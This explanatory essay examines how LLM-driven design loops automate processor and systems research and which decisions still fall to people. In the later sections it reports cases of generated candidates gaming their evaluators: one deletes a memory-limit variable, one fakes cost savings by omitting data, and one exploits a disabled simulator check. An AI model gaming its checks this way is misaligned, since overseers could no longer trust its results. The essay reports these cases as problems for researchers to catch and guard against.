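# How far human judgement can move up the design stack as AI systems automate research

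## The design loop and the forecast about the human role

In a design loop, a language model proposes candidate designs, a program tests and scores them, and the model uses the best ones to produce the next proposals. Engineers and scientists use such loops to speed up software, improve mathematical bounds and design parts of computer processors. People mostly make decisions before and after the loop runs. They first decide what the search starts from, what counts as better and what the candidates run on, and afterwards they decide whether to believe the result. Researchers now ask whether AI systems can take over those decisions, and how that would affect the pace of research.

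Most current loops descend from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a prompt sampler that assembles a request, language models that write new programs in reply, evaluators that run and score those programs, and a database that determines which programs feed into later prompts. The laboratory had shown in 2023 that a language model could find new mathematics by writing single functions, and AlphaEvolve extended this to entire codebases. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a year later the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's own AI chips. The method needs a problem whose solution someone can write as an algorithm and check automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system as a generator plus an evaluator, with the evaluator "typically provided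 by the user", and providing one takes a good deal of human judgement.

### One turn of the loop

Processor design is a convenient example. A processor can use data much faster than main memory can supply it, so it keeps copies of data it may need again in a small, fast store called the cache. When the cache is full, a rule called the cache replacement policy determines which data to remove. A simple policy, LRU ("least recently used"), removes the data that has gone unused the longest. Two other components come up later. A prefetcher predicts which data the program will need next and fetches it early. A branch predictor predicts which path the program will take at a branch, so that the processor can continue without waiting to find out.

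Architects compare such designs by instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions the processor completes in each tick of its clock. They usually estimate IPC with a software simulator instead of building a chip. The simulator imitates the processor tick by tick while replaying a trace, which is a recording of a real program running.

Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Architect*, built a loop of this kind at Carnegie Mellon University and later revised the paper. In the revised version, one turn of the search for a replacement policy goes like this:

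1. The system selects a parent from the designs in its database. The database keeps candidates in separate groups, or "islands", to preserve some variety.
2. It builds a prompt. The architect wrote one part in advance, and that part never changes. The rest is fresh: the parent's code, its score, diagnostics such as the number of cache misses, and feedback from earlier attempts.
3. The model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, returns two complete C++ files containing the changed policy, along with a declaration of every table and counter the design needs.
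4. The system checks and compiles the code, and a hardware model estimates chip area and power. A candidate that exceeds the seed by more than 30% on either gets a negative score and an explanation of the failure.
5. A simulator called ChampSim runs the survivors on 58 training traces, with 50 million instructions to warm up and 200 million that count.
6. The evaluator turns the 58 results into a single number.
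7. The candidate goes into the database with its score and diagnostics, and the next turn begins.

After 100 turns the best design faces all 213 traces, 155 of which the search never used, in runs five times as long.

The single number is the geometric mean of the IPC values:

score = (IPC₁ × IPC₂ × … × IPC₅₈)^(1/58)

Somebody chose the scoring rules; they are not facts about caches. Doubling the IPC on any one trace multiplies the score by 2^(1/58), a gain of about 1.2%, whether that trace was fast or slow to begin with. An ordinary average would give more weight to traces that already run fast. The model's prompt also states that cache misses do not affect the score, so a policy that misses more often can win if it avoids the misses that would have stalled the processor.

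### What people decide, and in what order

Kypriotis and colleagues leave the architect to choose the seed, the objective, the constraints, the training workloads and the guidance in the prompt. AlphaEvolve's users have a similar but shorter list, which Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* as a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. They also separate an inner loop, in which the machine generates and tests candidates, from an outer loop, in which a person frames the problem, reads the results and changes the set-up.

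People can easily overlook the outer loop when they report results. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design replacement policies and report that it produced a record-setting one for Google's workloads in two days, "without human intervention". That phrase fairly describes the inner loop, but the paper also describes a fair amount of human intervention around it. The researchers tried simple seeds before settling on Mockingjay, the strongest published policy, because simulation was too slow to start from weaker ones. When the models ignored the hardware limits or wrote sprawling code, the researchers made the prompt's wording stricter and added a penalty for length. A single full-length simulation could take over 12 hours, so they searched on runs a tenth as long, then found that some gains did not carry over to the full runs. They also checked by hand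 that the final designs could be built in hardware. The two days appear to count only the evolution. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that, with laboratory robots, unattended operating time can similarly conceal the work needed to obtain and assess a result.

The decisions form a design stack, which the table shows with the choice of topic at the top and the single candidate at the bottom.

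| Rung | What someone has to settle | In the cache example |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | What is worth studying | Whether replacement policies deserve the effort at all |
| Acceptance of results | When to believe the winner | Performance on unused traces; whether the design could exist as hardware |
| Objective | What counts as better, and within which limits | Geometric-mean IPC, with at most 30% extra area and power |
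| Workloads | What candidates run on | 58 traces spanning a broad range of cache-miss rates |
| Search strategy and prompt | Which designs to reuse, what change to ask for | Islands; invent something when progress stalls, refine while it continues |
| Seed | Where the search starts | LRU or Mockingjay |
| Candidate | What the next design looks like | A changed rule for evicting data |

The levels run roughly from narrow choices to broad ones, but AI systems need not take them over in that order, and the levels depend on one another. Whoever chooses the workloads must set aside the held-out traces that are later used to decide acceptance. A limit on chip area is part of the objective, but it also determines which candidates are possible. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* replaces the ordered levels with four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles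 the physical work, and who judges whether the evidence supports the claim. A laboratory platform can move samples and choose experiments by itself and still need an expert to identify what it made.

### The forecast

In the system Kypriotis and colleagues describe in *Agentic Architect*, the machine handles the lowest level of the design stack and people handle most of the rest. In the April 2026 version of the paper, they suggested that later systems could propose scoring functions, prompts and strategies for selecting workloads. The architect would then act more as a validator, and productivity would grow. In the revision, they instead emphasise that they leave these choices open on purpose, because what works depends on the component and the goal.

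The forecast bundles together three claims that can fail separately:

- AI systems can make these decisions well.
- The human work that remains is validation.
- Research becomes more productive as a result.

AI already makes the decisions well if "well" means producing a plausible first draft. In the interface that Bäuerle and colleagues built for AlphaEvolve, an assistant drafts the problem statement, the initial program and the evaluation function from a plain description. In internal tests, neither the user's description nor the generated set-up was always right the first time. So the designers added a trial stage, in which users run the set-up and inspect the output before starting a long search, and a second agent that looks for known ways of gaming the score. But the forecast requires more than a working draft. A search under machine-chosen conditions has to produce designs at least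 as good as those from a search under an expert's conditions, using the same amount of compute. The final comparison also has to use a measure that neither the expert nor the machine chose, because a system that chose its own measure could win by making the test easier.

The claim about validation is the weakest of the three, because people working on very similar systems disagree about which work will be left to humans. Gupta and colleagues expect the designer's focus to shift to "problem formulation, creative ideation, and experimental design". That work comes before the loop, and it overlaps with the work machines would take over under the forecast. Dimitrios Skarlatos, a co-author of *Agentic Architect*, seems to want the architect to work both before and after the loop. In Computer Architecture Today's *Architecture & Systems are Changing*, he wrote that the architect still chooses the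 foundation that the loop refines, and must verify a result against intent, explain why it works and check that it generalises.

There is evidence against a purely downstream role for people. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months and saw them work out what they wanted by running the system, examining the results and rewriting the problem. If goals form that way, someone who sees only finished results misses the stage at which the goal forms. Practice at AI companies also provides a different sort of counterexample. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) splits the delegation of AI research into execution, review and decision-making, and finds decision-making the least advanced. Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own six-level scale,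 but people still set the higher-level direction. Review has already largely gone to automated monitors, which is close to the reverse of the forecast, although most of the public figures concern monitoring agents for harmful behaviour and give little indication of whether a scientific result is true.

Productivity could disappoint even if the rest of the forecast came true. Skarlatos argues that the resources needed to score a design and the clarity of the score limit what a loop can produce. If a simulation takes 12 hours, a better prompt won't shorten it, though it may reduce the number of wasted simulations. And if an expert needs a week to validate a design, proposing ten times as many designs mostly adds to the backlog. Productivity could also rise even if other parts of the forecast failed. A model might write worse scoring functions than an expert and still speed up the work, because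 trying twenty of them takes so little effort.

### Where this sits on a scale of autonomy

Several research groups describe the same movement with numbered levels. The technical report on *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open 7-billion-parameter language model from Zhongguancun Academy, defines five. At L1, people run the workflow and AI helps with individual steps. At L2, AI carries out procedures people have specified. At L3, it adapts routine work but asks for approval on consequential decisions. At L4, it plans, executes and iterates by itself within objectives and constraints people define. At L5, it also identifies the research objectives and coordinates work across stages.

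By that description, the replacement-policy search is roughly L4 for one narrow task. Most of the forecast falls short of L5, even though the system would now write its own scoring function. In the scale's L4 entry for cleaning training data, the AI already develops its own quality criteria, as long as people supply the downstream goal. Writing a formula for "a faster cache within this power budget" is the same kind of task. Deciding to work on the cache in the first place would be L5.

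Nine core contributors to ZGCM-1 used the scale to rate the AI's role in 11 kinds of task on their own project, giving 99 ratings. The team placed deployment and the running and monitoring of experiments at L4. It placed the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms at L2, and no contributor rated either above L3. Only one of the 99 ratings was L5. These are nine people's opinions of their own workflow, and according to the report, the levels measure autonomy, not productivity or quality. The unevenness still matters for the forecast, because the processor loop does something that resembles L4 architecture design, while the ZGCM-1 team, building a language model in the same year, placed its own architecture work two levels lower. One likely reason is that a small trial run of a language model is a less reliable guide to the finished product than a processor simulation is,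 but this is a guess that the ratings cannot confirm or rule out.

Level numbers also do not carry over from one scale to another. On the six-level scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a system that chooses and runs experiments within a predefined question is at level 3. In *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), L4 requires only that results feed back into the next step, as they do in any design loop. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) separates control of the workflow, execution of tasks and authority over validation, and keeps a system at L2 while people have the authority to verify and accept its results. If machines wrote the objectives and people validated the results, as the forecast describes, a system might never get past L2 on that scale but would count as L4 or higher on ZGCM-1's.

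All these scales record who makes a decision, but not whether anyone still has to make it, and talk of automating judgement tends to blur the two. If a model writes the scoring function for a low-power processor, it must settle how much speed a given saving in power is worth, just as the architect would have done. The architect has delegated the decision, but it still has to be made, it can still be wrong, and someone is still responsible for the chip. Even L5, as the ZGCM-1 report defines it, does not eliminate external validation. A decision becomes unnecessary only when its outcome stops mattering. For example, nobody, human or machine, would have to choose a seed if every search reached an equally good policy from any seed, but in the processor searches the choice still made a difference.

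## What the architect's choices did in searches for processor designs

The two versions of *Agentic Architect* differ on how much the seed, or starting design, matters. In April 2026 Kypriotis and colleagues concluded that a search cannot make up for a weak seed. In the October revision, their best cache replacement policy came from a search that started from plain LRU, and it beat the one that started from Mockingjay, the strongest published policy. They changed the model, the traces, the scoring formula and the hardware limits between versions, so comparing the two is not a controlled test of any one factor. Each version still reports its results in enough detail to check several claims about what the architect contributes, and some of those claims fail.

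| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Traces in the final comparison | 11 | 213 |
| Traces that guided the replacement search | 5 | 58 |
| Candidates per run | 100 | 100 |
| Score for replacement policies | IPC minus a penalty for cache misses | Geometric-mean IPC alone |
| Hardware limit | None enforced | Caps on area and power |
| Speedup from the Mockingjay seed | 1.062 | 1.034 |
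| Speedup from a weaker seed | 1.050 (SHiP) | 1.042 (LRU) |

Each speedup is the geometric mean, over the traces, of IPC relative to LRU's. Speedups are comparable within a column but not across columns, because the columns use different traces.

### The seed

Mockingjay predicts when the program will next need each piece of cached data and evicts the piece whose predicted use is furthest away. SHiP, an older policy, predicts whether data will be reused at all, based on the instruction that fetched it. On the April traces, Mockingjay scored 1.056 before any search and SHiP scored 1.049. A hundred iterations of search raised Mockingjay to 1.062 and SHiP to only 1.050. Kypriotis and colleagues inferred that the starting policy, or seed, limits how good the result can be, and wrote that a weaker seed had never outperformed a stronger one.

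Their own figures seem to include such a case. They ran the search with two open-source programs, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, which differ in how they pick parents and what they do when progress stalls.

| Seed (April 2026) | Before the search | After OpenEvolve | After AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay | 1.056 | 1.062 | 1.048 |
| SHiP | 1.049 | 1.050 | 1.053 |

With AdaEvolve, the search from the weaker seed, SHiP, finished ahead, and the search from Mockingjay scored below Mockingjay itself. That can happen because the search uses only the training traces, while the table covers all 11. The two AdaEvolve runs may also have used different prompts, so the result does not prove that SHiP is the better seed. But changing the search program moved the Mockingjay result by 0.014, which is more than the 0.012 gap between seeds that the ceiling argument depends on.

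Two of the architects' choices complicate the apparent reversal in the October result. Early searches kept converging on Mockingjay's ranking signal, its estimate of when each piece of data will next be needed, so the architects forbade that signal in the prompt. They also gave the LRU run an area budget 30% above Mockingjay's. A budget 30% above LRU's own would have left little room to add anything, since LRU stores only the order in which the program last used each item.

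Both decisions depended on knowing Mockingjay well enough to judge what to forbid and how much silicon a good policy needs. So the architects contributed about as much to the LRU run as to the other one, but through the prompt and the budget instead of the starting code. The ban also suggests why the seed file may matter less with newer models. Mockingjay is in the published literature, and a model trained on that literature can apparently reproduce its central idea without seeing the code.

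LRU's win also depends on which traces are included. Without the traces from Google's data centres, Mockingjay leads by 1.064 to 1.057. A likely reason is that Mockingjay is a very poor seed for Google's traces. In the earlier ArchAgent work, Gupta and colleagues found that Mockingjay, the best published policy on the standard SPEC benchmark programs, ran 9.5% slower than LRU on Google's multi-core traces with prefetching switched on. Whether a seed is strong or weak therefore depends on the workloads.

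ArchAgent also provides the clearest example of a search discarding its seed. Gupta and colleagues ran two searches from Mockingjay on the same 11 Google workloads. One kept Mockingjay's core, added information about the path the program had taken to reach each instruction, and beat LRU by 5.4%. The other deleted Mockingjay's reuse prediction and eviction rule, ended up close to SHiP but with a faster way of learning, and beat LRU by 8.2%. In April, Kypriotis and colleagues had observed that the seed's core survived in all three of their domains and argued that a change that breaks the core is unlikely to win. That seems right only when the core suits the workload.

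The results of the two ArchAgent runs differed by 2.8 percentage points, even though the runs differed in only one setting, the length of each test simulation. The October gap between seeds is smaller, at 0.8 points, and Kypriotis and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for it, so luck could plausibly explain the whole gap.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has better data on how much luck affects the results. It calls loops of this kind AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS) and applies them to software such as databases, networks and cloud schedulers. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three search programs with two models on ten such tasks, running every combination three times. On a task about moving data cheaply between clouds, one combination averaged a cost of 927 with a standard deviation of 171. On a task about finishing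 jobs by a deadline on cheap machines that can be withdrawn at any moment, only one of the three search programs beat the published human policy on average. These two tasks don't involve cache policies, and the spread for caches may be much smaller, but nobody has published the repeated runs needed to check.

In the Berkeley experiments, starting the search from a stronger seed program helped on one task and hurt on another. For a task that reorders database tables so that a language model can reuse earlier computation, the search stagnated when it started from a very simple seed. Starting from the best published algorithm led to a new one of similar quality that ran three times faster. For the deadline task, a simple greedy seed gave better results than the stronger published policy, which restricted exploration. Cheng and colleagues then seeded the table-reordering search with several structurally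 different programs at once. The combined score rose to 0.7755, compared with at most 0.74 when every island started from the same published algorithm. They recommend using three to five diverse seeds, which a coding assistant can write. If that holds up elsewhere, choosing the single best seed will matter much less.

A clean test for processors would run each of the two seeds with and without the ban, three times each, for a total of 12 runs on one set of traces. The obstacle is the amount of simulation. One October run puts 100 candidates through 58 traces of 250 million instructions each, or up to 1.45 trillion simulated instructions. Model fees are not an obstacle, since a run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $65 in April.

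### The prompt

For the April paper, Kypriotis and colleagues compared a full prompt, which described known techniques and suggested combining or extending them, with a minimal one that gave only the problem. On branch prediction, the minimal prompt led to 27 new best designs in 100 iterations, against 15 for the full prompt, and to a final speedup of 1.100 against 1.096. On cache replacement, the final speedups were 1.053 and 1.049. They suggest that naming techniques anchors the model to known designs and encourages slow, elaborate code. Under the full prompt, 61% of the replacement candidates ran out of time before the simulator finished. The slow code might be enough to explain the result by itself, since losing 61 of 100 attempts effectively makes the search much shorter.

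The minimal prompt also contained expert advice, in the form of hints about where to look. The published excerpt describes the address of the requesting instruction as "the most underused signal" and includes a question about detecting changes of phase in a program.

The paper's data poorly support its stronger claims about prompts. It claims that minimal prompts consistently outperform prescriptive ones, yet two of its three best designs, the replacement policy and the prefetcher, came from full prompts. It also claims that the prompt matters more than the choice of model, but changing the prompt moved the result by 0.004, while results for the four models tested from the Mockingjay seed ranged from 1.052 to 1.062. The cheapest model, Kimi K2.5 at $4 a run, came second with 1.057 even though 34% of its candidates failed to compile.

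At Berkeley, researchers' hints helped or hurt the search depending on their content and timing. In scheduling database transactions, a hint about batching led the search towards poor designs, and without it the search found a greedy policy that was 30% faster. On two other tasks, generic prompts stopped producing gains after 12 and 8 iterations, and gains resumed after the researchers gave a specific hint. One of these tasks was to spread the parts of a large AI model evenly over many processors. The researchers suggested proportional allocation, and the search arrived at Hamilton's method, an eighteenth-century rule for sharing out seats in the US Congress, for a gain of 28%. Cheng and colleagues elsewhere present Hamilton's method as a case of AI importing an idea from a distant field, although in at least this run a person had first pointed the search in that direction.

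They therefore advise starting without hints and adding them when the score stops rising. Software can follow this timing rule. *MicroEvo* (2026) already uses a controller that changes the instructions when a processor search stalls, and *MOSAIC* (2026) credits gains in cache-policy search to a controller that stores past evaluations and recombines good designs.

### The score and the traces

The best illustration of why the scoring function matters comes from branch prediction. In April Kypriotis and colleagues scored each candidate on each trace as

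score = 10,000 × IPC − 200 × MPKI,

where MPKI is the number of mispredicted branches per thousand instructions. On a trace called wrf, the evolved predictor cut mispredictions by a factor of 3.5 and the program ran no faster. On another, gobmk, the predictor cut them by only 39%, from 8.53 to 5.20 per thousand, and IPC rose from 1.031 to 1.182. A wrong guess costs time only if the processor would otherwise have got on with useful work. If it is waiting for something else anyway, such as data from memory, better guesses don't help.

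A search that rewarded accuracy alone would therefore have wasted effort on wrf. The chosen formula limits this problem but does not remove it. On gobmk, the change earns 1,510 points for speed and 666 for accuracy. On a trace like wrf, cutting mispredictions from 3.5 per thousand to 1 would still earn 500 points, as much as raising IPC by 0.05, with no gain in speed. The April formula for cache replacement had the same structure, and avoiding 100,000 misses earned as much as raising IPC by 0.01. By October, the replacement score no longer included misses.

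The architects also chose a machine on which better branch prediction would make a measurable difference. They simulated a wider processor with a 20-cycle penalty for each wrong guess, because a narrow core with a negligible penalty hides the effect of the predictor. This choice was reasonable, and it shows how much of the measured gain depends on choices that are not reflected in the score.

The choice of traces to guide the search matters at least as much. The April replacement policy reached 1.13 on the five traces that guided the search and 1.004 on the six that did not. Part of this gap may be overfitting, but replacement policy may also have little effect on the six unseen traces, in which case no policy would gain much on them. Telling these explanations apart would require Mockingjay's average on those six.

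The headline speedup of 1.062 covers all 11 traces, including the five that guided the search, and most of it comes from one trace, xalancbmk. The evolved policy ran 1.49 times as fast as LRU on that trace, which accounts for about 60% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. Kypriotis and colleagues warn that replacing gcc with xalancbmk in the training set lowered overall performance by 4%, because the trace's extreme sensitivity led the search to specialise on it. Yet the winning policy almost certainly trained on xalancbmk, since its speedup alone would have lifted the average for the six unseen traces to nearly 1.07 had it been among them. The case for avoiding the trace is therefore weaker than it sounds, and without repeated runs the 4% could also be partly chance.

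The branch predictor similarly gained 2.3% on its training traces but only 0.1% on the rest, apparently measured against its seed, and gobmk alone produced about nine tenths of the overall improvement over the seed. The prefetcher, by contrast, trained on just three traces and did slightly better on the unseen ones, 1.77 against 1.74. Those three happened to cover regular strides, pointer-chasing and streaming, and the access patterns in the other traces are mostly mixtures of these. Picking them required knowing how the programs use memory. Kypriotis and colleagues concluded from the prefetcher's results that an architect should look for varied access patterns rather than a large number of workloads.

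Gupta and colleagues tested ArchAgent's replacement policies only on longer stretches of the same workloads that had guided the search. The policies gained 0.9% over Mockingjay on SPEC after 18 days of searching, and 5.3% over SHiP on the Google workloads after two days. These results show that the gains last over longer runs of those workloads, but not how the policies would perform on unfamiliar programs. That may be fine for a company that runs a known set of programs, and the paper argues for specialised designs anyway.

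### Limits, loopholes and stages

With no enforced limit on size, the April replacement policy grew from Mockingjay's 168 KB of storage to 783 KB. That storage would take up more than a third as much space as the data in the 2 MB cache it manages, for a 0.6% gain over Mockingjay. An architect with that much silicon to spare might do better by making the cache bigger. The search broke none of its own rules, because extra storage carried no penalty until the October caps on area and power.

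Gupta and colleagues had found with their 48 KB cap that a written limit is not enough. In *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a size check into the successor system's loop. Every candidate prefetcher must include a function that adds up its own storage, and the evaluator rejects any design over budget. The weakness is that the model writes the function that measures its own design, so the researchers used other language models to check that the sizes were accurate and then inspected the final design by hand. That design used 31.1 KB of the 32 KB allowed for the first-level cache and was also within its limits at the other two levels.

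Some choices change which designs a search favours without anyone noticing. The simulator ChampSim does not support skipping the cache when the processor writes data, and it contains a check against doing so. Gupta and colleagues needed the simulator to run fast, but compiling it for speed removes the check. One of their early policies skipped the cache on writes, and the simulator dropped those writes along with all the memory traffic they should have caused. The policy appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%. The output did not reveal the error, because a simulator that replays traces never checks whether the program computes the right answer.

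The Berkeley researchers ran into similar trouble and found that it mattered a great deal how much of the code the model could edit. When the model could rewrite whole files, one candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit and ignored the resulting error. Another appeared to cut costs by 90%, but only because it left out part of the data it was supposed to deliver. Cheng and colleagues recommend confining the model to small edits in a marked region at first, so that it can't change the limit.

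People made their biggest contribution to ArchAgent v2 by dividing up the problem. The system was competing in the 2026 Data Prefetching Championship, in which entrants design prefetchers for all three levels of cache. The original ArchAgent made little progress when it had to change all three prefetchers together, because an improvement at one level could cancel the gains at another, and each evaluation was slow. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore had the system evolve the first-level prefetcher until progress levelled off, freeze it, do the same for the second level and then the third, and only then work on all three together. They began at the first level because most of the gains in human entries to the contest had come from that level.

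After two months of searching, the resulting design beat the contest's baseline by 3.8% and the winning human design, BertiGO, by 0.3% on workloads that the organisers had held back. Its strengths and weaknesses reflect how the researchers staged the search, which is about the clearest example in these papers of a human decision shaping a finished hardware design. With one processor core and little memory bandwidth, it gained 4.6% on the baseline, while BertiGO gained 2.6%. With several cores, it lost to BertiGO by about 1.5%. The researchers had left multi-core tests to the final stage because they run so slowly. In the stage before, when the system tuned all three levels together on a single core, the researchers gave double weight to low-bandwidth tests as a stand-in for multi-core tests.

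### What the searches built

In April, Kypriotis and colleagues analyzed their three evolved designs and found the same structure in each. All three retained the core of the seed and added predictors around it, a mechanism for choosing between them, and some way of adjusting to the running program. The individual parts mostly matched published techniques, but the team considered the coordination between them new.

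The prefetcher is the most impressive example. It started as a single map of accesses to each page of memory and ended as six prediction engines. Every 256 accesses, it re-evaluates each engine and temporarily switches off those performing poorly. The code grew from 143 lines to 606 and the storage from 3 KB to 87 KB, still less than the 103 KB used by Berti, a leading published prefetcher. The speedup over no prefetching rose from 1.59 to 1.76. The paper reports this as an additional 17%, meaning percentage points, but the processor ran only about 11% faster than it did with the seed design.

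The branch predictor search rediscovered two well-known published designs and merged them, although its seed contained neither. At Berkeley, a search that began from random transaction schedules also arrived at the best published algorithm. Cheng and colleagues think the paper describing it was probably in the model's training data. They find the result on a variant of the problem with no published solution more reassuring, because there the search found schedules that finished 60% sooner than that algorithm's.

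Gonzalez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 candidates from the first stage of their search and found that about half contributed to no improvement. The average proposal stayed near the baseline throughout, even as the best one improved. The largest jump came between days 20 and 30, when the system combined three lines of design that had developed separately. A language model classified 65% of the changes along the winning line as architectural and far fewer as fine-tuning, so the search did more than adjust constants. The researchers nonetheless describe the finished prefetcher's novelty as limited and the models as good synthesisers.

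If the parts come from the literature, then the architects of the past forty years supplied much of the design through the model's training text. The architect who runs the search determines which of those parts are worth using by choosing the traces, the score and the penalty for storage.

### The division of labour

The Berkeley group is the most explicit about how work is divided between people and AI. The first of its two papers, *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), divides systems research into five stages: formulating the problem, building an evaluation framework, devising a solution, evaluating it, and writing the paper. ADRS automates the third and fourth stages, and the group expects it to have no effect, good or bad, on the other three. A person can still steer later prompts through an outer loop.

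In a survey, 31 PhD students reported spending 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% on evaluation. If both fell to zero and the rest stayed the same, a project would take a little under 60% of its former time. That saving is substantial, but much smaller than the speedups suggested by the table of results, where most searches match or beat published work within one to twelve hours for no more than $20.

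Those hours leave out the time researchers spent on prompts, evaluators and experimental set-up. Cheng and colleagues did not record that time because it is hard to measure consistently, but they estimate it at a few hours to a few days per task. So for many of the tasks, the people probably worked longer than the machine did. Different students ran the case studies in parallel with widely different settings, so the first paper cannot show which of their choices helped. The follow-up partly addresses this with repeated runs. One test varied how much detail the evaluator reported back to the model on the deadline task. Reporting only the total cost gave a 7.7% reduction, reporting a full breakdown of every trace gave 10.2%, and reporting the five worst scenarios gave 13.0%.

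Even with good feedback, Cheng and colleagues had trouble specifying what they wanted. In the search for an algorithm to spread an AI model over many processors, they struggled to decide how much an even load should count relative to the algorithm's speed, and eventually weighted the two equally. One early candidate achieved an even load by assigning zero weight to 97% of the model's components, so they added a rule that every component must receive at least one copy and ran the search again.

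## Letting the system choose its own search strategy and prompts

In most design loops, a person chooses the search strategy before the run and sometimes has to step in later. One standard test problem is to pack 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. According to *AdaEvolve* (2026), which introduces a rival system, OpenEvolve gets stuck on this problem unless someone stops the run after 100 iterations and restarts it with settings for refinement. Several groups have automated that intervention, and some have also automated the prompt or the whole workflow. Some of the gains are large, but many of the headline results each come from a single lucky run.

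### How EvoX replaces a failing strategy

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, automate part of the outer loop by treating the search strategy as one more program for a language model to rewrite. The strategy picks a parent, chooses other candidates to show the model as inspiration, and asks for a small refinement, a structural redesign or a change of any kind. The outer loop works like this:

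1. The current strategy runs for a window of W trials. Liu and colleagues set W to a tenth of the budget, so a run of 100 trials has windows of 10.
2. The system compares the best score at the end of the window with the best score at the start.
3. It gives the strategy a score, J, and stores it with the strategy's code and a description of the candidate population.
4. If the gain reaches a preset threshold, the strategy stays. Otherwise GPT-5 writes a new one. Its prompt includes a successful past strategy to modify, other past attempts, and statistics on the current population, such as the spread of scores and the time since the last improvement.
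5. The system checks that the new strategy works. If it doesn't, the system retries a limited number of times and then goes back to the old one.
6. The new strategy takes over, and all the existing candidates stay in the database.

The strategy's score is

J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W

Suppose the best score rises from 2.0 to 2.1 in 10 trials. The gain is 0.1, the logarithm of 3 is about 1.10 and the square root of 10 is about 3.16, so J is about 0.035. The same gain from a starting score of 1.0 would give a J of only 0.022. The logarithm gives more weight to gains from higher scores because they are usually harder to achieve. The raw gain alone triggers the switch, and J only influences which past strategies the model builds on.

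The size of that bonus depends on the units of the score. On a task with scores in the thousands, starting from 4,000 instead of 2,000 raises the logarithm by only 9%. On a task with scores of a few hundredths, doubling the starting score nearly doubles the logarithm. If a search starts at zero, its first strategy gets a J of zero, however much it improves the score. One of the paper's example runs started at zero and made most of its progress early.

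A bigger limitation is that the scores in the formula come from an evaluator that people supplied, and the model is instructed not to change them. EvoX therefore lets the model choose how to search, while people still set the goal. If the scoring function rewards the wrong thing, a better strategy will only help the system find bad solutions faster.

### What the outer loop gained

| Task | Best human result | Best rival AI system | EvoX |
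|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, sum of radii | 2.634 | 2.635 (AlphaEvolve) | 2.636 |
| Placing AI models on shared GPUs | 21.89 | 26.26 (ShinkaEvolve) | 30.52 |
| Frontier-CS, median score out of 100 | not given | 56.2 | 75.5 |

Higher is better in every row. The first two EvoX figures are the best of three runs of 100 iterations each. The open-source systems had the same budget, but AlphaEvolve's is not public. The circle-packing margin is only about one part in 20,000 when the scores are given to more decimal places.

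The much bigger GPU result comes from a single run. The three runs with GPT-5 averaged 27.67, so the other two must have averaged about 26.2, no better than ShinkaEvolve. EvoX's best run with Gemini 3 Pro reached 26.26. One run in six found a much better algorithm, which is useful to anyone who can do six runs but of little help in predicting the next one.

Frontier-CS is more convincing because it covers 172 open-ended programming problems. AdaEvolve, which adapts its search mostly through fixed formulas, reached a median of 75.15 on it with 50 model calls per problem. Its mean was 61.3 against EvoX's 62.6, so on this benchmark, having a model rewrite the strategy's code worked barely better than a good adaptive rule.

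The best test of the outer loop is to switch it off. EvoX starts by choosing parents at random, and an appendix to the paper reports what happens when the search simply carries on that way. These are averages over three runs:

| Task and model | OpenEvolve | Random choice throughout | EvoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal filtering, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.735 |
| Circle packing, GPT-5 | 2.531 | 2.491 | 2.632 |
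| Transaction scheduling, GPT-5 | 3,860 | 4,124 | 4,292 |
| Cloud transfer cost (lower is better), GPT-5 | 852 | 659 | 662 |
| Table reordering, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.728 |

Rewriting the strategy clearly helped on the first three tasks and made no useful difference on the last two.

With GPT-5, random choice beat OpenEvolve's hand-designed strategy on five of the six systems tasks, so part of EvoX's lead over OpenEvolve comes from dropping a poor strategy rather than learning a good one.

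*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared purpose-built search systems with two simple methods: sampling programs independently from a model and keeping the best, or generating programs in rounds and showing the model some earlier ones that ran. With equal budgets, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting. Changing the search space (the set of programs the search could reach) made more difference than changing the search method, and in most loops a person still defines that space.

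An adaptive strategy can help in tasks such as signal filtering, where the goal is to write a filter that smooths noisy data without lagging behind it. Random choice stalled at a score of about 0.53. In the example run, EvoX first tried refining only the best program, which did not help. It then began pairing programs with different strengths, such as a smooth filter with a fast one, which raised the score by 0.119, the largest gain. Later it switched to bolder redesigns, which added 0.056, and finally to small refinements, which added 0.022.

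In a circle-packing run, by contrast, the random starting strategy produced about 93% of the total gain in the first 21 trials. Later strategies produced the rest, which was still enough to turn an ordinary packing into a record one.

The paper's main ablation starts EvoX from four other strategies on a geometry problem, the Heilbronn triangle. Each time, EvoX did better than a version that kept the starting strategy fixed. This shows the starting strategy matters less when the system can change it, but it doesn't show whether the model's choice of replacement matters. The published ablations don't include a control that switches to a random strategy at each stall, which would help separate the effect of the model's choice from the effect of switching at all.

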